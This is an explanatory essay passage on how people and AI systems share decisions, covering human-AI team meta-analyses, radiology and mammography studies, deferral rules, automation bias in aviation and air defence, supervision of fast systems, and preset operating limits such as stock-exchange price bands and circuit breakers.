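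*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar imbalance. Participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those (20.8 per cent of all trials). Even if every override of wrong advice had led to the right answer, participants would have been 11.1 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. Explanations and separate advice for each type of data led people to follow correct advice more often, but did not help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

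Accuracy counts every error equally, which can make a reviewer look worse than they are. If each of the 40 errors that the first reviewer corrected would have done ten times as much harm as each of the 60 they introduced, the review prevented 400 units of harm and caused 60. A hospital or an army may reasonably accept lower accuracy in return for fewer disasters, but it has to check that its reviewers catch the dangerous errors.

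### What the experiments add up to

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare experiments that used different scores, it uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

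| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, in choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, in creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

AI therefore usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would, on average, have done better to use either the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. Teams gained where people were stronger than the AI.

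One of the experiments illustrates this well because it used the same interface and participant pool for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the team 69, so people changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On the birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the team 90, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 percentage points of error. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

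The results varied so much that the average poorly predicts how any particular team will perform. The sample also leaves out tasks that neither side can do alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the average loss mostly reflects that arrangement. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

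Generative AI has become far more capable since these experiments ended, but the pattern has held. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier sample. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the person or the AI, whichever did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on 171 comparisons, because most papers included no test of the AI alone. The plausible ranges for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so this figure does not prove that teams have got worse.

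Teams that divided the labour did better in the new analysis, which supports splitting work instead of sharing it. But this result is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the labour may have differed in other ways. The analysis also relied on AI agents for searching, reading and extraction, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### Why good predictions did not help radiologists

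According to Knowable Magazine, about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. Most of these tools support radiologists rather than replace them.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probability for each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Some radiologists read the same patient's X-rays with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart in one version of the experiment. Because most of these conditions have no definitive test, the study used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

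The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. They moved their estimates about 18 per cent closer to its own, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly. The clinical history, by contrast, cut their average error by 4 per cent.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

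The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its score is in a patient with the condition than in one without it. For two independent sources, the correct weights are b = d = 1. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. This is the opposite of automation bias, in which people follow a machine despite contrary evidence.

Giving the AI's score too little weight can't explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because even a small adjustment in the right direction helps. The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the score as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a shadow puts the chance at 60 per cent. The AI then reports 30 per cent. A radiologist who treats this as independent evidence becomes more confident,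 because 30 per cent is high for an average patient. The radiologist should instead become less confident, because 30 per cent is low for an X-ray with such a shadow.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this mistake moves judgements in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of readings, where the AI's help raised the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 25.1 per cent, it moves them in the right direction without overshooting, and the error fell by 0.095. In the other 52.4 per cent, it can overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses nearly cancel.

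A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' unaided estimates with the AI's scored 0.88 on AUC, the measure used for sepsis models, while the AI alone scored 0.85. Radiologists who combined the information in their heads did not get this improvement.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide whether an X-ray shows airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is expensive enough, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, usually without seeing the AI's score. The best split reduces costly errors and saves $4.90 a patient in radiologists' time. They conclude that radiologists should work mainly "next to as opposed to with AI".

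The conclusion is persuasive for this kind of tool, though not for every radiologist, since 48 per cent improved with the AI. The algorithm dates from 2019 and reads only images. A better one would take over more cases under the same calculation, but it would not stop people from counting the same evidence twice. Training might stop them, but the experiment did not test it. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether the result applies to generative AI, which can discuss a case rather than only score it.

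### Deferral as a rule

Agarwal and colleagues' split is a form of deferral, in which software passes some cases to a person instead of deciding them. For each case, the software does the following:

1. Estimate the machine's expected loss, which is its chance of being wrong times the cost of being wrong.
2. Estimate the person's expected loss on the same case.
3. Add the cost of the person's time to the person's figure.
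4. Send the case to the side with the lower total.

Many systems send a case to a person whenever the machine is unsure, without checking whether the person would do better. Suppose the machine has a 30 per cent chance of error on each of two X-rays. One is blurred, and a radiologist would also get it wrong 30 per cent of the time. The other shows a rare implant that any radiologist would recognise. Referral to a radiologist helps only with the second. Computer scientists have therefore built systems that learn which cases people handle well, as well as which ones the machine is likely to get wrong. Campagner and colleagues trace this work to David Madras and colleagues, and note a later proof that finding the best such split is, in general, computationally infeasible, so designers have to use approximations.

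A shorter decision window moves the cut-off because people make more mistakes in a hurry. In an invented example, every wrong decision costs £100 and a reviewer's time costs £1 a minute. The machine's chance of error is 2 per cent in 700 of the 1,000 cases, 11 per cent in 100, 20 per cent in 150 and 40 per cent in 50.

| Time to review a case | Reviewer's chance of error | Reviewer's total cost per case | Cases sent to the reviewer | Expected errors in all 1,000 |
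|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5% | £10.00 | 300 | 29 |
| 2 minutes | 10% | £12.00 | 200 | 45 |
| 30 seconds | 24% | £24.50 | 50 | 67 |
| 10 seconds | 44% | £44.17 | 0 | 75 |

Since an error costs £100, the reviewer's total in pounds is also the cut-off in per cent. A reviewer with five minutes should take every case where the machine's chance of error is above 10 per cent. With ten seconds, the cut-off is 44 per cent, and the machine should keep even the cases it gets wrong 40 per cent of the time, because the reviewer would do worse.

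The value of a reviewer's time also depends on how busy they are. In the first row, 300 cases at five minutes each take 25 hours to review. Time spent in a queue comes out of a case's decision window, so a sensible rule raises the cut-off as the queue grows and lowers it when reviewers are free.

### Where deferral breaks down

A machine estimates its own error from past cases, so the estimate is least reliable on unfamiliar ones. Suppose 50 of the 700 easy cases above belong to a new type, on which the machine is wrong half the time but still reports a 2 per cent chance of error. It makes 25 mistakes on these cases instead of the expected one, and the rule sends none of the 50 to a person. Credit scores during the pandemic's payment holidays may have misled automated lenders in this way. Software can flag inputs unlike anything in its records, but it won't catch a familiar-looking case whose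 meaning has changed. If people review a small random sample of cases, they will eventually find both kinds.

The same sample helps with another gap in the records. Once the machine decides a type of case by itself, nobody learns how a person would have done on it, so the estimate in the second step slowly goes out of date.

Misplaced confidence affects people too. Some designs rely on people to pass on cases they are unsure of. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, with no money at stake, participants withheld judgement 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. With money at stake, participants who had AI advice still withheld judgement only 7 per cent of the time. A design that shows people the AI's answer and then relies on them to admit doubt will therefore detect very little of it.

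Deferral also leaves people with only the hard cases, so their past average error rate no longer applies. Suppose a doctor gets 5 per cent of 1,000 cases wrong: 2 per cent of the 800 easy ones and 17 per cent of the 200 hard ones. The machine gets 12 per cent of the hard ones wrong. A rule that uses the doctor's overall average compares 5 per cent with 12 per cent and sends all the hard cases to the doctor, who then makes 34 errors where the machine would have made 24. To avoid this, the hospital needs the doctor's error rate on each type of case.

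Even that record may change once the rule is in use. A radiologist who knows that the software has already removed the clear X-rays may expect disease in everything that is left. Agarwal and colleagues mention this risk and the possibility that people might respond strategically to the new arrangement, but their calculation includes neither. Reading only hard cases all day is also more tiring, and a trainee who never sees an easy case has little to learn from.

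### Fixed lists and mutual dependence

An older approach divides the work once, by type of task. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared people with the machines of the day. According to the report, people were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts and exercising judgement, while machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, repeating tasks, calculating and doing many things at once.

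Some entries on the list are now out of date, especially pattern recognition. A more lasting problem is that machines are often better at some of the work within a task and people at the rest. In the radiology experiment, the AI did better on X-rays that it scored as almost certainly clear, and people did better where it was uncertain. A list that assigned "reading X-rays" to either side would have been wrong about many of them. Lists do help with fast work, because everybody knows beforehand who does what.

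In 2014, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues published an alternative called coactive design. They also named observability, predictability and directability as requirements for joint work. For each step of a task, designers ask who can do it, who could help, and what each would need to know from the other. Some steps are impossible without help, while in others help only makes success more likely. A fixed list would leave out this second kind of help.

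A cloudy patch on one of the chest X-rays may be pus from pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough. The doctor has this information, but it isn't in the AI's input. A fixed list or deferral would give the case to only one of them. A coactive design would let the doctor enter it and see how the AI's estimate changes. The design could also have software combine the doctor's information with the AI's, since the radiologists did that badly.

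The evidence for coactive design is weaker than the argument for it. Johnson's team used it in a 2013 contest for simulated disaster robots and won, but one win isn't enough to tell how much the method contributed and how much was the team's skill. Mutual dependence also takes time to develop. Lou and colleagues note that teammates learn to anticipate each other's needs by training and working together repeatedly, and a software update may undo some of that learning.

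Some designs let the division shift during the work. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model a planning team in which the machine's authority U changes at the rate

0.45T + 0.35S − 0.25σ,

where T is the person's trust, S is how far the two share a picture of the situation, and σ is uncertainty about the environment. The last term is meant to withdraw authority when conditions become volatile. In their example, T is 0.40, S is 0.25 and σ is 0.35, a level they call elevated, and the rate is +0.18. At those levels of trust and shared awareness, uncertainty would have to exceed 1.07 before the machine lost any authority, so the brake hardly works until trust has already fallen. The weights are assumptions and the study has no human data. It also treats trust as a reason to hand over authority, whereas deferral asks how often the machine is wrong,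 which is safer because people can trust a machine that is wrong.

### When the advice arrives

When people and machines share a case, the result depends partly on which answers first. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, had 17 people watch the ground from a simulated drone and decide within about 2.5 seconds whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed an AI's classification. In some blocks, the AI answered faster but less accurately than in others.

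When the AI's advice was right, people were right 87 per cent of the time with the fast AI and 90 per cent with the slow one. When it was wrong, they were right only 50 per cent of the time with the fast AI and 61 per cent with the slow one. Baker and colleagues think the delay gave people time to form their own view. That is plausible, but the AI's speed and accuracy changed together, so either could explain why people may have relied on the two systems differently.

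Baker and colleagues also combined the recorded answers into simulated teams of eight. When the AI's advice was wrong, the teams were right 74 per cent of the time with the fast AI and 100 per cent with the slow one. The fast advice seems to have led many people to the same mistake, which adding more people does not correct. The team members never worked together, so a real crew that could talk might do better or worse.

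Asking people to answer before they see the machine's prediction preserves their own judgement, but they may then hold on to it too firmly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered first. When they and the AI disagreed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of switching at one confidence level would have a 37 per cent chance one point higher and a 25 per cent chance two points higher. Their reluctance to switch helps only if confident people tend to be right. Clinicians also answered first in all seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, and in four of them the team still did worse than the machine.

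A short decision window pushes people towards the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, measured how far people moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Time pressure raised the average from 0.48 to 0.54. At those averages, someone who first estimated 20 per cent and then saw an AI estimate of 40 would answer 29.6 without time pressure and 30.8 with it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

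Relying more on the machine under time pressure can be reasonable, as the deferral table shows, because hurrying worsens people's judgement but not the machine's performance. However, people under pressure may follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. If there is time, an organisation can collect the person's answer before showing them the machine's. A ship's crew with 20 seconds to decide does not have time for this, so the navy has to decide in advance which cases the crew will judge and which it will leave to the software.

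## Why people supervise fast systems badly

A navy that leaves some decisions to software usually still has someone watch the software and stop it when it goes wrong. To prevent a bad action, that person must notice that something is off, understand what is happening, doubt the machine enough to check it, decide what to do, and intervene in time. The chance of success is a product of five chances,

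P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅,

where each p is the chance of managing one step after managing all the earlier ones. Suppose a supervisor notices 30 per cent of faults and manages each later step 95 per cent of the time. They prevent about 24 per cent of the bad actions. If they always made the right decision, the figure would rise only to 26 per cent, but if they noticed twice as many faults, it would rise to 49.

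### The job that automation leaves

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied how people supervise automated systems in chemical plants and other process industries. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

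People are bad at watching displays on which little happens. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective visual attention to such a display for more than about half an hour. Industrial plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Some managers made operators log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

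*Understanding* a fault takes preparation. Operators who ran a plant by hand kept a picture of its current state in mind, and some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. An operator who must suddenly take over has no such picture. Automation can also hide the early signs of a fault. If a tank has a slow leak, for example, a controller may keep the level normal by pumping faster, and the operator sees nothing unusual until the pump can't keep up.

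*Doubt* is difficult for another reason. The plant's operator has to check decisions as the computer makes them, but the computer is there because it makes those decisions better or faster than people do. Bainbridge called such checking "an impossible task". At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

She advised that the response must be automatic if a failure develops within seconds. If engineers can't make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, she advised them not to build the plant. In slower failures, operators who have practised a response until it is second nature can gain some time.

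Bainbridge reasoned from cases and earlier experiments, and did not measure how often supervision fails. Most of the later measurements concern noticing and doubting.

### When the system misses something

Automation bias includes trusting a machine's output and assuming that all is well when it gives no alert. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two errors that result. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a driver does not brake because the car gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or label. Errors of omission are harder to catch because nothing prompts the supervisor to check.

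A small experiment from July 2026 measured both errors. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten professional mammogram readers examine 60 cases without help, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, for the 14 cancers the software missed, the median share readers caught fell from 71 per cent without the software to 39 per cent with it.

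Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these missed cancers slightly less often when they used the software, at 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain the whole fall. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

The software also marked suspicious areas in 14 cases without cancer. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of these with the software and 21 per cent without it, so the false marks did not cause more false alarms. The scores beside the marks may have reassured them. In one healthy case, the marks had scores of only 10 and 35 per cent, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two.

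Everyone read the cases without AI first, so the order may have affected the results. Two-thirds of the cases had cancer, compared with well under 1 per cent in ordinary screening. The large fall also applies only to cancers that the software missed. If the software misses a share m of cancers and helps readers find g percentage points more of the others, they find more cancers overall when

(1 − m)g > 32m.

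If the software misses 10 per cent of cancers, g must exceed 3.6 points, and if it misses 30 per cent, g must exceed 13.7 points. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists using software found more cancers overall, so the gains presumably outweighed any losses of this kind.

### When the system is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested errors of commission more directly. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to put mammograms into the standard categories that determine a patient's next step. The radiologists saw suggested categories that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

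| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the first two, weighted by how many of the 40 cases each covers. The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time, so only the very experienced radiologists did as well as someone who accepted every suggestion. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* gives that group's average experience as over 15 years. The right and wrong suggestions were for different mammograms, so harder cases could explain part of the gap, but probably not a fall of 60 points.

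Experience partly protected these radiologists, but it doesn't always help. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in 1998 that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* People also predict their own behaviour badly. In flight-simulator tests, every pilot who received a false alert telling them to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

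People make similar errors with advice from language models. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had received about 20 hours of training in using AI, written cases to diagnose with ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored about 85 per cent, while those who received deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73 per cent.

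This bias is hard to remove because following a reliable machine is often reasonable. Suppose a machine is right 99 per cent of the time and a person 90 per cent, on questions with two possible answers, and that they err independently. They disagree in 10.8 per cent of cases. The machine is right in 9.9 per cent of all cases and the person in 0.9 per cent, so the person should defer in 11 of every 12 disagreements. To recognise the twelfth, where they could correct the machine's error, they need evidence about the particular case, because judging by the machine's general record alone, they would always defer.

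In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study who defers to advice in a military task. After five practice rounds, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. In most rounds they then saw a suggestion, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

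People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. A random suggestion contradicts the first answer about half the time, so if people switched only when the suggestion contradicted them, they gave way in nearly half of those cases. They had some reason to give way, because they had scored an average of 2.65 out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing.

When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer. The chance was 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know only a little. But switching includes taking good advice as well as bad, so a lower rate does not by itself show better judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of relevant switches that led to the right answer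 rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 as their knowledge of AI increased.

Telling people that the AI had been extensively tested raised switching by less than 2 percentage points, and making the task harder raised it by about 3.5. The harder rounds could combine less time with a more obscured aircraft, so the result can't isolate the effect of time pressure. The drone and pathology experiments described earlier are more direct evidence that people give more weight to the machine when hurried. The survey tested ordinary adults, who may behave differently from a trained crew.

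### Taking over without practice

If automation handles 99 of the 100 disturbances an operator used to deal with each year, the operator gets one chance a year to practise, and that one is likely to be among the hardest. Bainbridge warned that experienced operators who only watch a process gradually lose their skill and may make it unstable when they take over. She also worried that early automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience.

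The best-known measurement of skill loss in medicine comes from Poland. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four centres performed without AI, either in the three months before the centres introduced AI to help find growths or in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent before to 22.4 per cent after.

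The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the study did not randomly assign which doctors became used to AI, so the later patients may have been different or the doctors busier. It also had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, which could have shown whether detection was falling anyway. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have lost no skill and only become less attentive when the software was off. If so, they might need only a reminder, not the practice that would restore a lost skill. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to regular sessions without AI could help distinguish between these explanations.

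The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a more extreme example of a difficult takeover. The autopilot disconnected because of inconsistent speed readings, and the crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall despite the computer's warnings. All 228 people on board died. Kahn and colleagues report concerns that years of automated flying had weakened pilots' skills. They also report that the crew faced a flood of other alerts, so we can't tell from this accident alone how much of the confusion came from a lack of practice.

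Military commanders may have the same problem with judgement. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders learn to size up an uncertain battle quickly by repeatedly making decisions themselves. They want officers to record their reasoning, practise challenging AI advice and keep a way of working without it. The argument is plausible, but they have not tested these remedies on commanders.

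### Patriot, Aegis and the *Vincennes*

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air defences have similar controls. A crew can identify and engage targets by hand, approve each launch after the system identifies a target, or watch while the system fires by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used these systems.

| | Army practice with Patriot by 2003 | Navy practice with Aegis |
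|---|---|---|
| Usual role of the system | Official guidance made automatic engagement the default | Sailors identify aircraft even when the system could do so |
| Reason or assumption | Ballistic missiles leave very little time | Parts of the system may be faulty |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills | Manuals stress the crew's own responsibility |

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In some of that year's Patriot friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack on a wrongly identified track. The approval added little because the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and technical failures, including displays, software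 and operating rules that did not suit the mission.

The Navy taught its crews to be more sceptical. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning, and told crews to send other aircraft to look if they received no reply. But if time was short, they had to assume that an aircraft without a correct reply was an enemy. Doubting the equipment would therefore protect a friendly aircraft only if the crew had time to check.

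In July 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats, and its crew had been warned of a possible attack that weekend. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and had identified it as civilian. The crew reported a descending military aircraft. Navy investigators thought that, under stress, some of the crew had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected.

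Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of bias against automation. That may go too far, since misreading a correct display is different from considering what it shows and rejecting it. Either way, less automation would not obviously have helped, but more might have, if software had compared the crew's report of a descending aircraft with the recorded altitudes and flagged the contradiction.

The two services' accidents can't show which approach is safer, because there were too few of them and because a land battery surrounded by friendly aircraft has a different job from a ship. The accidents do show that a crew can fail by trusting a wrong track or by misreading a correct one, and that giving the crew more authority wouldn't prevent either mistake.

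### What the remedies achieve

*Training* to counter automation bias has had mixed results. In one aviation experiment it reduced errors of commission but not omission, while in another it reduced omissions among student pilots. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained too, but Qazi and colleagues did not compare them with untrained doctors. Training for a takeover has a clearer purpose, because it replaces practice that automation has removed. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or using simulators where that would be unsafe. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

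Explanations meant to reveal a machine's bad reasoning did little to help clinicians spot bad predictions in a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. The experiment asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced a biased prediction, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the small improvement could easily be due to chance.

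A forced delay can work better than an ordinary explanation of the AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared such explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by having them answer before they saw the advice or making them wait for it. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less. Delay is also a problem when many cases are waiting, since a one-minute pause before a one-minute review halves the number a reviewer can handle.

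*Seeded test cases* are planted examples that the supervisor should catch. They address people's tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. In a simulated baggage check that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Airport scanners now insert images of fictitious weapons and tell the screener immediately after each one that it was a test.

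If a reviewer handles 200 cases a day and one in 50 is planted, they will see 80 planted cases in 20 working days. If they catch 60, their detection rate is about 75 per cent, give or take 10 points. An organisation could not learn this so quickly from real errors that occur once a week. The planted cases take up about 2 per cent of the reviewer's time.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling them about each staged failure soon afterwards should reduce that risk, though they may still learn to recognise the staged ones. A crew with live missiles should face staged failures only in exercises, since it could otherwise mistake a real airliner for a test or fire at a planted target.

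*Interface changes* can help with noticing and understanding, although more alerts can make things worse, as with Citigroup's list of 711 warnings. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to display their target values. Chen's team suggested adjusting mammography software to miss fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss a false mark more easily than they can notice a cancer the software hasn't marked. But that may require more marks, and readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none.

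In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars in the United States after regulators investigated hundreds of crashes and found that Autopilot did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. The recall was a software update that made warnings more prominent and suspended automated steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It included no training, and by April 2024 regulators had opened another investigation into whether it was adequate.

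Adding a second supervisor often helps less than people expect. In simulated flights, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. Making people accountable for their accuracy reduced automation bias in experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues. Dratsch recommends both accountability and showing how confident the AI is, but his experiment tested neither.

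### Does approval amount to control?

At a hearing on 16 September 2026 (announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026), some human-rights advocates told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, questioned what an approval button achieves. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA was concerned about how little time now passes between finding a target and striking it.

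ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from an American advocacy group, puts most of the responsibility on design. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a military has fielded a system. An operator can't make an opaque system transparent during an engagement. ARI therefore wants systems certified before the military awards a contract.

Others have more confidence in operators. At the same hearing, Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston called for specialised training, which assumes people can learn to supervise these systems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers too often treat people's variable behaviour as a problem to eliminate, when training, procedures and automation all depend on it. Stanislav Petrov's refusal to believe a missile warning is a good example of such behaviour being useful. If accuracy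 is a fair measure of resistance, the very experienced radiologists also resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones.

The critics' case is stronger when a decision takes seconds or when the system gives no sign of its mistake. Trained operators have a much better chance of catching a mistake when they have several minutes and a source of information the system does not use. At Minab, several people reviewed the target and may have had enough time, but they seem to have relied on the same wrong record.

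An armed force could test its reviewers by planting wrong targets in an exercise. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten wrong ones. A reviewer who refuses 5 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the right ones stops half a wrong strike on average, no better than refusing targets at random. A reviewer who refuses half of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the right ones stops five wrong strikes and delays about 50 sound ones. Both approve about 950 targets, so the armed force can tell almost nothing about how much control either reviewer has from the number of approvals.

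## Control through limits set in advance

When people don't have time to approve each action, they can still set a system's operating limits in advance, which define where, when, against what and how much it may act. They then watch the results and revise the limits. A workable set of limits has four parts.

| Part | Stock exchange | Implanted defibrillator | Ship's air defence |
|---|---|---|---|
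| Permitted actions | Match orders to buy and sell | Pace or shock the heart | Fire at incoming objects |
| Numerical bounds | Price close to its recent average | Heart rate above a set level for a set time | Speed, height, direction and hours |
| Conditions for stopping or handing over | Price stays at the edge of its band | Heart rate slows, or the device has given its last shock | The permitted hours end, or the crew orders a hold |
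| Review | Yearly count of pauses | Doctor checks the recordings | Commander revises the bounds as intelligence changes |

Software can check a limit in millionths of a second, which uses almost none of the time available for a decision. The people who set the limit can debate it for months beforehand, but they have to judge a whole class of cases that they can only imagine.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

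American exchanges keep each share's price within a band. For a large company, the band usually extends 5 per cent either side of the average price over the last five minutes, so a $25 share can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading in the share then stops for five minutes unless someone buys at that price or the seller cancels first. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 countdowns in 2025 and 10,763 pauses, 22.5 per cent more than in 2024, so traders moved the price back within 15 seconds in about eight of nine cases.

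Because the band moves with the price, it catches sudden price changes but not gradual ones. If a share falls by 1 per cent a minute, its average price over the past five minutes is only about 2.5 per cent above the current price. The share therefore stays inside its band even as it loses a quarter of its value in half an hour.

A market-wide halt covers this gap because it measures the fall from the previous day's close. If the S&P 500 drops 7 per cent, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent drop stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent drop ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m.

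Before 2020, market-wide circuit breakers had halted trading on only one day, in October 1997. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic then caused four halts within ten days (MWCB Working Group, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*, 2021).

| March 2020 | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 9:34:13 | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12th | 9:35:44 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
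| 16th | 9:30:01 | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18th | 12:56:17 | 9.8% | 5.2% |

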